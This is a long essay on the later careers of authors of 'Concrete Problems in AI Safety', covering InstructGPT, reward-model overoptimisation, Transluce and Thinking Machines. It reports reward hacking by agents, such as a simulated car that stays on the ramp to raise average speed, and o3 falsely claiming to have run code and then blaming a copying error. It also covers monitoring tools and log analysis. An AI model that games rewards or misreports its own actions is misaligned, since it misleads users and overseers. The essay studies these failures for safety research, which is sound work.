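OpenAI combined PPO with human feedback to train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Long Ouyang and colleagues, including Schulman, Christiano and Jan Leike, described it in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022).

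About 40 contractors wrote good responses to a range of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those responses. The contractors then ranked several responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, much as Christiano's team had done with video clips. Finally, the researchers used PPO to train the language model to write responses that the reward model scored highly. Here the situation is the text so far, the action is the next word or part of a word, and the reward model scores the response once it is complete.

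The researchers did not use the score alone as the reward. They subtracted a penalty:

reward = *R*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

*R* is the reward model's score for response *y* to prompt *x*. π is the probability that the model in training would write that response, and π₀ is the probability that the model from the first step would. The penalty grows as the model in training becomes more likely to write responses that the earlier model would rarely have written. The researchers used this penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what people have rated.

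The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When a task required answers based only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it showed no clear improvement on tests of social bias, and because it had learned to do what people asked, it was more offensive than GPT-3 when somebody asked it to be.

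So the same training made the model more truthful in one respect and much easier to sell. OpenAI soon made the InstructGPT models the default in its paid service. It then applied nearly the same steps to a newer model to make ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, with trainers writing both sides of sample conversations. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, credits Schulman with leading the human feedback work that resulted in ChatGPT.

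Schulman suggested in December 2025 that ChatGPT could have come much sooner. He was speaking on a podcast from Cursor, which makes AI coding tools (*John Schulman on dead ends, scaling RL, and building research institutions*, 2025). According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, which appears to summarize the same interview, he thought a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, in 2018 or 2019. He also called Universe, the collection of games that produced the circling boat, "a deeply correct idea, just a decade too early".

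If he is right about GPT-3.5, developers mainly lacked the know-how. This supports Christiano's argument that somebody would soon have built something like ChatGPT. But it also means that publishing a training method can speed up AI development considerably, even when the researchers' aim is safety.

### How much optimisation is too much?

Leo Gao, Schulman and Jacob Hilton published "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) six weeks before ChatGPT's release. It is the closest of Schulman's later work to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They wanted to measure when training for a high score starts to exploit a reward model's mistakes, a form of reward hacking.

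Asking people to judge the results at every stage would have been expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the *gold* reward model and treated its judgements as correct by definition. They used its choices between pairs of responses to train smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and checked the results against the gold score.

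They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* selection, the language model writes *n* responses, and the software keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other way was reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases they measured how far the results had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives about 5.9. With *d* as the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the change in the gold score:

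best-of-*n*: *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α reflects how much the proxy helps at first and β how much its errors hurt later. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Because *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the KL divergence at that second point is four times its value at the peak.

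Larger proxies allowed more improvement before the gold score fell. More data also helped, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but did not exploit the proxy more than smaller ones. Increasing the penalty used in InstructGPT's reward did not improve the gold score at a given distance. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers cautioned that this could depend on their settings.

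The gold model stood in for human judgment, but it belonged to the same family as the proxies and may have shared some of their blind spots, so real overoptimisation could be worse. The experiment also depended on treating the gold model's scores as correct. When people can't tell whether an answer is good, they have no such score and can't see when further optimisation starts making answers worse, so scalable oversight remains unsolved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did provide evidence that the damage follows a regular pattern, which a developer with a trustworthy measure could use to decide when to stop optimising.

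ChatGPT showed a mild version of the effect. OpenAI acknowledged at its release that the chatbot was wordy and overused certain phrases. The company blamed overoptimisation and trainers who had preferred longer answers because they looked more thorough.

### From head of alignment to a competitor

In the spring of 2024, Schulman helped lead the OpenAI team that prepared new models for products. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, resigned in May. OpenAI had created that team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and had promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

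Leike explained in a series of posts on X that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He thought safety had taken second place to products. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joins rival LLM developer Anthropic* (2024) quotes him saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind". OpenAI broke up the team and made Schulman its head of alignment science. On 28 May it announced the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano would join two years later, and named Schulman as a member. Leike joined Anthropic the same day.

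The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices. Before they were up, in early August, Schulman announced that he was going to Anthropic too. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup*, quotes his statement. He said he wanted to "deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work with people deeply engaged with the subjects that interested him most. He denied that he left because of a "lack of support for alignment research" at OpenAI, praised its leaders for their willingness to invest in that research, and described his decision as personal.

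Leike and Schulman gave opposite accounts of the same company within three months. Both may have described their experience accurately. Leike's team worked on systems that did not exist yet and competed for computing power with teams that had products to release. Schulman came from one of those product teams, and he took over alignment just after Leike's complaints had embarrassed the company, when its leaders had good reason to be generous. He was also a founder saying goodbye to old colleagues. But politeness did not require him to raise the subject, let alone contradict the obvious interpretation of his departure, so his leaving can't count as further evidence for Leike's complaint.

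Anthropic seems to have offered Schulman something he couldn't easily get at OpenAI. By his account, it offered colleagues who cared about the same questions and a job in which he could do the research himself. He had just been managing OpenAI's alignment work and sitting on a committee that reviewed its safety, so he gave up a good deal of formal influence to move there.

### Six months at Anthropic

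Schulman left Anthropic in February 2025. The Information was first to report his departure, and on 6 February Goldman wrote that he was joining Murati's start-up, which did not yet have a public name. She cited two unnamed people who had heard about the move directly from those involved. Murati's company declined to comment, and Schulman did not answer Goldman's email. She wrote that his reasons were unclear.

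Schulman confirmed on X that he had left Anthropic, saying that he had enjoyed working there but had found another opportunity very compelling. He did not say why. Later that month, Thinking Machines Lab launched publicly with Schulman as chief scientist, confirming the reports from unnamed sources, who had given no motive for his move.

Schulman had chosen Anthropic to concentrate on alignment, but he left for a company whose main stated purpose was different. Nothing he said publicly at the time makes clear why. He may have changed his mind about alignment or about Anthropic, or he may simply have wanted to help start a laboratory again, as he had in 2015.

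### Models that customers can change

Thinking Machines says it wants to fill three gaps: scientists' understanding of advanced AI has fallen behind what the systems can do, knowledge of how to train them is concentrated in a few laboratories, and people find them hard to adapt to their needs. The company raised about $2 billion in mid-2025, at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product.

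Thinking Machines released its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a service for *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Most companies that sell fine-tuning let customers do little more than upload examples. Tinker customers write the training program themselves, choosing the data and the objective, and run it on an ordinary computer. The company's servers do the heavy calculations on a large model and send back the results. Built In's *Meet Thinking Machines Lab* lists researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Berkeley among the early users.

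Tinker is affordable because it does not change the whole model. It uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves each large matrix of weights, *W*, as it was and adds the product of two thin ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a *rank* of 8, *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as *W*. Many customers can share one copy of the large model, each with its own small set of additions.

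In "LoRA Without Regret" (September 2025), Schulman and colleagues at the company studied how much performance is lost by taking this shortcut. For reinforcement learning, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning even at a rank of 1. This is because an attempt that only succeeds or fails gives the model at most one bit of information, so even a very small addition can store what the model learns from many attempts. When a model learns by imitating text, LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning once there is more to learn than the additions can hold. The results were public, and the project was the kind of hands-on work Schulman had said in 2024 that he wanted to do.

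The company then lost several of its founders. Andrew Tulloch went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI hired co-founders Barret Zoph, the technology chief, and Luke Metz, along with the researcher Sam Schoenholz, Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Murati wrote that the company had parted ways with Zoph, while an OpenAI executive said the hires had been planned for several weeks. Outlook Business' *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Takes Talent Hit* presented the hires as part of a wider contest for senior researchers. Soumith Chintala, a creator of the machine-learning software PyTorch, replaced Zoph. Schulman stayed and was still chief scientist when Patel interviewed him in September 2026.

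In July 2026 the company released its own model, Inkling, whose weights anyone can download. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026), the model has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was concentrating on customisation rather than trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks.

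### Who should decide what AI wants

Five days before Inkling came out, Thinking Machines published *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, its case for keeping people involved. The essay is unsigned, so it shows the position of the company whose research Schulman leads, not necessarily his own view on every point.

The argument starts from the economist Friedrich Hayek's explanation of why central planning fails. Much useful knowledge is local and changes constantly, and the people who have it often can't write it down. A shopkeeper rearranging a display uses this kind of knowledge. AI can do without human help in chess or mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden, but most work is different. A model trained in one place and then frozen will miss what people learn on the job, so its users should be able to keep changing it.

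Thinking Machines applies the same reasoning to values. If a few laboratories decide how AI behaves, whoever takes control of them gains enormous power. The company also worries that governments and businesses will stop caring about people's interests once they no longer need people's work. It wants many models with different values, trained by the people who own them, and calls this *decentralised alignment*. It argues that instructions in a prompt are not enough because they change a model's surface behaviour but not its deeper habits.

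Schulman made a related point in his own name in September 2026. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of Schulman's conversation with Patel, he said that even if AI did all the technical work, people would still have to define what they want. He called this the first part of alignment. He said companies need large teams to finish their models because somebody has to judge how a model should behave in countless situations.

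Thinking Machines sells customisation, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The larger problem is that even experts find it hard to choose an objective. OpenAI's researchers rewarded an agent for its score in CoastRunners, and its boat circled in a lagoon. Tinker lets thousands of organisations choose their own rewards, and many will know less about reward hacking than OpenAI did. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a reward model learned very little from fewer than 2,000 comparisons, and a small business may not have that many. Local knowledge helps people recognise a bad result, but it isn't enough to write a reward that prevents one.

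The company's own model, Inkling, also shows how hard it is to get variety. According to 张, Schulman complained to Patel that developers of open models train them on Claude's output, so the models all write like Claude. But Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, in the last phase of training Inkling.

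### Releasing weights safely

A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes widening access in stages. A few trusted users would get a new model first, then the public would use it under monitoring, and the developer would release the weights last, if at all. Tinker is a useful intermediate stage because customers can change a model while the company watches for misuse and can cut them off.

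Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned versions of the model to obey harmful requests and measured how much they could help with weapons or cyberattacks. This is more informative than testing whether the normal model refuses, because an attacker would fine-tune it in the same way. The altered versions gave no help beyond what existing open models already offered.

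That standard is easiest for a developer behind the frontier to meet. The test is whether a release adds to the existing danger, so each open model that somebody else publishes makes the next one easier to justify. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models improve, and says it has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move from one stage to the next.

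The next release broadly followed the staged plan. On 6 November, The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters* reported that the new model was at first available only through Tinker. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests were complete. It seems unlikely that testers could have found a serious problem and had it fixed on that schedule, though the company could still have postponed the release.

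### Self-improving AI and coordination

Schulman is less alarmed about self-improving AI than Amodei or Christiano, although he also expects rapid progress. On 11 September 2026, the day before Amodei called for a slowdown, Patel asked him why the world might still not have superintelligence in 2036. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people and then starts to "feel dumb after a month or so", and he thought there might be more of these cycles than people expect. Models write far more code than a person can, but that does not make a researcher a hundred times more productive, because the work stalls wherever the model has poor judgement or cannot check itself.

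He was answering a question about why progress might be slow, and this was not his main forecast. In the same conversation, according to 张, he guessed that AI would surpass the best human experts at all intellectual work done on a computer within three or four years. He and the other two guests also found it plausible that AI would make researchers ten times as productive within two years. So he and Amodei seem to disagree more about how sudden the change will be than about whether it is coming.

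His clearest remarks on slowing down AI development date from May 2024, when he was still at OpenAI. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, he discussed what to do if AI that could match people at most work arrived within a year or so. He thought OpenAI might want to slow its training and deployment until it was confident it could handle such a system safely. He also thought the largest developers would have to agree on limits, because otherwise each would be tempted to compromise on safety to stay ahead. Cursor discussed the subject with him in December 2025, under the heading "Will the labs coordinate if the world needs them to?"

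Such an agreement is easier to reach when only a few companies can build strong models, but Thinking Machines wants many more people to be able to build them. These aims are compatible as long as customers only adapt models that others have trained, because limits on the largest training runs would still involve few companies. If open models approach the frontier, the aims conflict, because an agreement to restrict deployment cannot bind everyone who has already downloaded the weights.

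## Jacob Steinhardt: a university post and a nonprofit laboratory

Jacob Steinhardt is the only one of the six who became a professor. He finished his doctorate at Stanford in 2018, spent time at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI over the following year, and joined the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019. In October 2024 he and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher at MIT, launched Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining AI systems. He is its chief executive and has kept his university post.

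LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, also lists Steinhardt. But its page *Jacob Steinhardt* describes only his work elsewhere and gives him no title at LawZero, so it is not evidence of a third job. Bengio advises Transluce, which may explain the connection.

### From mathematics to untrusted data

Steinhardt started at MIT intending to become a mathematician. In a June 2021 interview for Imbue's podcast, *Jacob Steinhardt, UC Berkeley*, he recalled that a summer of research in combinatorics was fun but left him wondering what good it did. He tried economics, biology, cognitive science and robotics. By 2011 he expected AI to have a huge effect on the world within 50 or 100 years. He had read both that it could be very dangerous and that it could be one of the best technologies ever invented, and he chose machine learning partly to find out which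 to believe.

At Stanford, Steinhardt first studied how a system with little computing power should search through a very large set of possible answers. Deep learning soon made most of that work unnecessary. He then tried to specify formally what a program should do, found this too hard, and instead studied when people can rely on software. A programmer can safely use a function if she can check the conditions under which it works. He began studying distributional shift because nobody can tell from a single input to a machine-learning system whether it has occurred.

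He thought human values made the problem worse. A system can correct its predictions about the world as it keeps getting new evidence, but it may get much less evidence about what people want, especially if it acts too fast for them to respond.

Steinhardt spent his last two years at Stanford studying data that somebody has corrupted, the subject of his thesis, "Learning from Untrusted Data". Suppose an attacker uses fake accounts to supply two-thirds of a system's training data. The false data could form two sets, each as large and as coherent as the real one, and no algorithm could identify the real set. An algorithm could still train a separate model on each set, and one of the three models would be right. Steinhardt said in the interview that the practical significance of this was unclear, but he credited his work from those two years with getting him an academic job.

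### Choosing a university

Steinhardt took a year off before starting that job, spending four months at Open Philanthropy, two on holiday and six at OpenAI. LawZero calls the OpenAI position a postdoc, while SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, calls him a research scientist.

Steinhardt learned the importance of scale at OpenAI. He tried visualisation tools that Olah's Clarity team had designed for other networks. In networks trained on a reduced set of images, the later layers sometimes produced what he called mush, while networks trained on the full set gave much more meaningful pictures. He left OpenAI far more interested in large experiments, because small ones often miss what happens at scale.

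Steinhardt had a reason to stay at OpenAI. In the 2010s, companies such as DeepMind attracted safety researchers with more resources, research time and prestige than universities could offer, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Another researcher, who took a post at Cambridge, wrote in *AI x-risk reduction* that people inside a company may influence how it develops and releases advanced AI, but found these arguments "far from definitive".

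Steinhardt's own statements explain his choice only indirectly. On the Future of Life Institute's page *Jacob Noah Steinhardt*, he wrote that society needs better forecasts of AI, better tools for understanding and aligning it, and a community of people ready to act. He wanted to help with all three, "starting from a foundation of basic research". A professor can train some of these people and work on a problem for years without having to turn it into a product.

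The COVID-19 pandemic began about six months after Steinhardt arrived at Berkeley, and he set aside most of his other work for three months to study it. So many people were trying to help that the best ideas did not clearly win. He concluded that the real heroes were the people who had spent a decade developing mRNA vaccines before anyone needed them. He had already chosen the university by then, so this is better evidence of why he stayed than of why he came.

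He applied the same thinking to measurement. Long temperature records helped people recognise heat waves and fires as part of a trend, and he wanted comparable records for AI before it did serious harm. His group collected multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects into a test now called MMLU, which developers have used widely to compare language models. Transluce says Steinhardt designed it, but he gave most of the credit for his group's data sets to his student Dan Hendrycks.

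### A revised list of problems

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, contains a "revised and expanded" list of the problems in the 2016 paper. Schulman and Steinhardt were two of the six people who wrote the earlier paper. The new list groups the problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

| Problem in 2016 | Its place in 2021 |
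|---|---|
| Distributional shift | Kept under robustness, with more emphasis on rare and extreme events |
| Reward hacking | Renamed "proxy gaming", under alignment |
| Negative side effects | Renamed "unintended consequences", under alignment |
| Scalable oversight | No heading of its own; parts remain in the discussions of honesty and human approval |
| Safe exploration | No heading of its own; a brief suggestion that systems learn constraints and caution |

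Most of the additions concern monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted better ways to notice when a system behaves strangely, to make its stated confidence match its accuracy, and to find hidden functions that an attacker has planted in it. They also added unplanned abilities to the list of problems, such as the arithmetic GPT-3 learned as it grew, without specific training. They warned that a system trained to win human approval might learn to deceive people because deception sometimes earns more approval.

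The new list also covers attackers, whom the 2016 paper had mostly left to other researchers. Under systemic safety, it proposes using machine learning to defend computer networks and to help political leaders make better forecasts. These additions make the list more complete but harder to use as a research agenda, since it extends from image classifiers to decisions in a nuclear crisis.

Hendrycks and his three coauthors also cautioned against leaving safety to companies, although two of the four worked at Google and OpenAI. Competition can push a firm to cut corners, as it did at Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. They argued that a strong research community could make safety cheaper for companies, and that regulators could demand more once workable methods existed. A university or nonprofit can contribute to such research without building a frontier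 model.

### When larger agents did worse

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt used simulations to test whether reward hacking, one of the original problems, gets worse as agents become more capable. They used four environments: road traffic, the response to an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine *proxy* rewards for these environments, each different from a *true* reward that represented what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the proxies, scored them on the true rewards, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

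In one traffic simulation, an agent controls a car joining a busy highway. The true goal includes keeping the average journey short, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp.

The average speed can be higher if a new car never merges onto the highway. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and merging would slow everyone, including the new car, to 25. If the new car stays stopped instead, the average over all 21 cars is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6. That is higher than 25, even though the new car's driver never gets home.

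The true reward fell as networks grew in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell suddenly at a particular size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues called these changes *phase transitions*. They are dangerous because a developer who sees steady improvement across a series of small agents gets no warning that the next, larger one might do worse. Comparing the two rewards early in training would not reliably give a warning either, since they were positively correlated in most cases.

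Two of the five cases depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the epidemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions sooner and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The researchers counted this as a failure because the true reward also includes political cost, and the public may resent early restrictions, but many people would call it a success. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The researchers scored them as a patient who wants the cheapest treatment would. They put an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so the extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. The traffic results are more convincing, because hardly anyone wants a car to stay on the ramp.

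The researchers also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing each one with a smaller agent that people had checked. At regular steps they took the probabilities that the two agents gave to possible actions, *P* and *Q*, and measured how far apart these were. One of their measures was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = ½(*P* + *Q*)

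Averaged over a run, this scored a bad agent higher than an acceptable one 89% of the time in one traffic task but only 45% of the time in the epidemic task. Guessing would give 50%. Every detector they reported did poorly on at least one task. Each test also used only 10 to 23 agents.

Later the same year, Gao, Schulman and Hilton reported more reassuring results from language models, where the damage was gradual and no worse in larger models. The studies differ in too many ways to contradict each other, but together they mean that a developer can't assume either pattern in a new system. Pan and colleagues needed only simulators and small networks, and one of the trusted agents had a single layer of four units. A university can afford experiments like these, but they provide little direct evidence about frontier language models.

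### The case for public tools

Steinhardt was already moving towards larger models by 2023, when he won a fellowship to build AI systems that "can help to understand other AI systems", according to Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*. He and Schwettmann turned this project into an organisation, Transluce. In their founding letter, they gave two reasons for starting it.

The first was a conflict of interest, because companies that sell AI cannot be the main judges of whether it is safe. Outsiders need their own tools, which should be open for anyone to check. Olah, by contrast, studies Claude from inside the company that sells it. Steinhardt and Schwettmann planned to start with models whose weights are public, let other researchers find mistakes in their methods, and then take the methods to companies and governments.

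The second was scale. People cannot read millions of conversations or inspect every neuron, but they can train AI agents to do much of that work and report what they find. Training and running these agents takes engineers and a lot of computing power, which a laboratory can provide more easily than a group of doctoral students can. That is probably why Steinhardt founded one alongside his university post, though the letter emphasises the public interest.

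One early tool, Monitor, describes in words what a language model's neurons respond to and lets users turn them down. A reader of the letter asked Meta's Llama model how many *r*s are in "berry" and got the answer zero. Monitor showed active neurons connected with Indian cities and currency, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama answered two. Monitor let a member of the public find a plausible cause and test it without Meta's help, though one example doesn't show how often such repairs work.

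Another reader raised the more serious objection that the public "will Goodhart any metric you hand over to it". A developer could train a model until an open tool stops finding problems, even if the problems remain. The reader suggested offering evaluation as a service, so that the evaluator would know how many times a company had tried a test. Publishing a tool lets people find its faults but also makes it easier to game. Transluce could publish its methods and keep some tests secret, but then nobody outside could check those tests.

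### What o3 claimed to have done

Transluce's best-known investigation concerned o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI gave Transluce access to an earlier version, which could not run code but often told users that it had. In one conversation it claimed to have run a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT" and copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large prime number, and the model gave a number that it claimed to have checked with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake.

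To check whether these were isolated cases, Transluce produced thousands of conversations. People wrote some of the prompts, and AI agents called *investigators* wrote many more, asking the model how it had reached its answers. The researchers searched the transcripts with Docent, a Transluce tool that uses language models to find and group patterns of behaviour. False claims about running code were common enough to form clear groups, and OpenAI's reasoning models made them more often than its ordinary chat models.

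The investigators were looking for this behaviour, so their results don't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it. But o3 also gave false answers in OpenAI's own tests, 33% of the time on a set of questions about people, compared with 16% for the older o1.

Transluce suggested several causes. If training rewards only a correct final answer, a model gains nothing by admitting that it can't do something. A model trained with a code tool may also act as if it has one when the tool is no longer available. OpenAI's software also removed the model's private reasoning after each reply, so if a user later asked how it had found a number, the model had no record to consult and could only make up a plausible explanation. Transluce could not test these suggestions properly because only OpenAI had the necessary details of o3's training.

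The behaviour resembles reward hacking as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it. A large model learns to look good to whoever is judging it, which is hard to notice from the answer alone. It rarely abandons its task as obviously as the boat in the lagoon did.

### Checking the record as well as the score

Steinhardt and researchers from Princeton, Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere applied this lesson to AI agents, which may take thousands of steps to finish a task. Most tests of agents record only whether they passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argued that evaluators must also study the *log*, the full record of what an agent received, did and produced. The log can show, for example, that an agent passed by finding the answer online or failed because a tool was broken.

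Their main example was the airline section of τ-Bench, in which an agent handles customers' requests and must follow company policy. They looked at *pass^5*, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds on a task 80% of the time would succeed five times in a row only about 33% of the time.

The researchers used Docent to look for tasks that the test might have graded wrongly, starting with those that almost every agent failed and those where stronger agents did relatively badly. They then checked each one by hand and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. When the researchers removed these tasks, the average score of 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

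The two figures imply an average of only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so half of the test had been measuring almost nothing. The rise doesn't mean that the agents were twice as capable at ordinary airline work as people had thought. A rise was also likely because the researchers looked first at tasks that agents had failed. But the check by hand makes it less likely that they simply threw out hard questions, and Kirgis and colleagues later learned that another team had independently found many of the same faults.

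The logs also showed a weakness that wasn't visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated airline customer pressed the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Critics can reply that log analysis only moves the problem, because one unreliable language model is now judging another. Kirgis and colleagues answered that spotting a particular behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the whole task, and that people should check a sample of the judgements. This is reasonable for a conversation with an airline, but it becomes harder as transcripts grow. *Transect* (2026), which presents another transcript-analysis tool, warns that tests are becoming longer, more complex and more parallel, so evaluators can reliably learn less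 about an agent.

### Computing power, access and money

Transluce is responding to this growth by using more AI for oversight, which costs money. It sought $11 million for the year in a funding appeal from about the end of 2025. It planned to spend 60% of that on expanding its existing research, including a tenfold increase in computing power. The $11 million is close to the annual budget of the US government's testing centre, while Thinking Machines had raised about 180 times as much.

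Transluce also depends on companies for access. It can study a model with public weights whenever it likes, but it could test o3 before release only because OpenAI allowed it to. METR, which also tested o3, had little time, limited information about the model and no access to its internal reasoning. Transluce helped found the AI Evaluator Forum, which has published AEF-1, a standard for the minimum access and independence that outside evaluators should have, but companies can ignore it. Publicity gives them some reason to cooperate, and Transluce says its o3 report got more views on social media than OpenAI's announcement of the model.

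The companies need Transluce's tools too. Transluce says that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic, DeepMind and Thinking Machines, and that it was part of the safety analysis of Claude 4 before the model's release. Their use of Docent spreads good methods inside the companies, as Steinhardt and Schwettmann had hoped. It also gives Transluce a reason to stay on good terms with companies whose models it criticises.

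Transluce relies on philanthropy to protect its independence, saying that donations let it put the public interest first even when commercial incentives conflict with it. Earned revenue provided about 20% of its funding at the time of the appeal, and it also works as a contractor for the European Union's AI Office. Transluce hoped to raise $2 million of the $11 million through Manifund, a website for charitable projects. In June 2026, Manifund's *Jacob Steinhardt* page showed a balance of $40,250, from four gifts of $10,000 and one of $250.

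The appeal does not name the major donors, so readers cannot tell from it whether any has a financial interest in an AI company. Transluce also wants its earned revenue to grow into "a sustainable business". That would make it less dependent on donors, but revenue from AI developers would bring back the conflict of interest that Steinhardt and Schwettmann founded Transluce to avoid.

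## Dan Mané: from Google to a project for paying open-source contributors

Dandelion Mané, listed on the 2016 paper as Dan Mané, is the only one of the paper's six authors whose published biographies show no later work in AI safety. Mané built visualisation software at Google Brain, then moved to Protocol Labs, a company developing decentralised internet technology, to create SourceCred, a system for rewarding people who contribute to open-source software. Later they helped make an art project.

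### Watching a model train

Mané graduated in philosophy from the University of Chicago in 2013. According to *Dandelion Mane*, a Protocol Labs Research staff biography, they joined Google Brain as a software engineer working on data visualisation and machine learning. Their best-known project there was TensorBoard, a set of charts and diagrams that comes with TensorFlow, Google's free software for building neural networks.

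Training a network can take days, so engineers need to know early if something is going wrong. TensorFlow's *TensorBoard* page lists the tool's displays. One charts the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, and a flat line may mean that the model has stopped learning. Histograms show how the network's weights change over time. Another display converts embeddings, the long lists of numbers a network uses to represent words or images, into a picture where similar items should appear close together.

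TensorBoard also draws the model as a diagram of its calculations. In a simple model, one node multiplies the input *X* by the weights *W*, and the next adds a constant *b* to give *WX* + *b*. A modern network has too many steps to draw this way without simplifying the diagram. Mané worked on this problem at Google with Wongsuphasawat, Smilkov and colleagues in *Visualizing Dataflow Graphs of Deep Learning Models in TensorFlow*.

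At first, hardly anyone outside the TensorFlow team could add a new kind of chart to TensorBoard. In September 2017, Google published a standard API for writing plugins that do this. A plugin has one part that collects data during training, another that serves the data and a third that displays it in a web browser. Zeng and Tunney (2017), in *Build your own Machine Learning Visualizations with the new TensorBoard API*, credited Mané and William Chargin with "crucial roles" in building the API. One master's student had already used it to show a live video of the numbers inside a network as it trained.

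These tools are no more useful to safety researchers than to anyone else who trains a network. Olah's feature visualisation was meant to reveal what a network had learned, while TensorBoard mostly shows whether training is going as planned, and it charts only what somebody has chosen to record. A chart of the score in CoastRunners, for example, would have made the circling boat look like a success.

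It isn't clear what Mané contributed to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper lists Mané last and marks only Amodei and Olah as equal contributors. Neither Mané's Protocol Labs biography nor a later one from an art gallery mentions the paper. Olah's search for authors at several institutions can't explain why Mané was included, since the paper already had two other authors from Google Brain.

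### Paying for open-source work

Mané presented TensorBoard at Google's 2017 TensorFlow conference (Pinch of Intelligence, 2017). SourceCred was a Protocol Labs project by 26 October 2018, when they posted *SourceCred Manifesto* (2018) under the username teamdandelion. Mané therefore probably moved from Google to SourceCred between those dates. In the manifesto, they gave no reason for leaving Google and did not mention AI.

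The manifesto is about paying people who work on open-source software. Much of the world depends on this software, which anyone may use and change, but many of its maintainers earn nothing from it. Mané wanted each project to issue its own digital token, called *grain*. Contributors would earn grain for their work and sell it to backers who wanted to support the project. A project would also pass 20% of its grain to the open-source projects it relied on, so that money from a popular application would reach the maintainers of the basic software it was built on.

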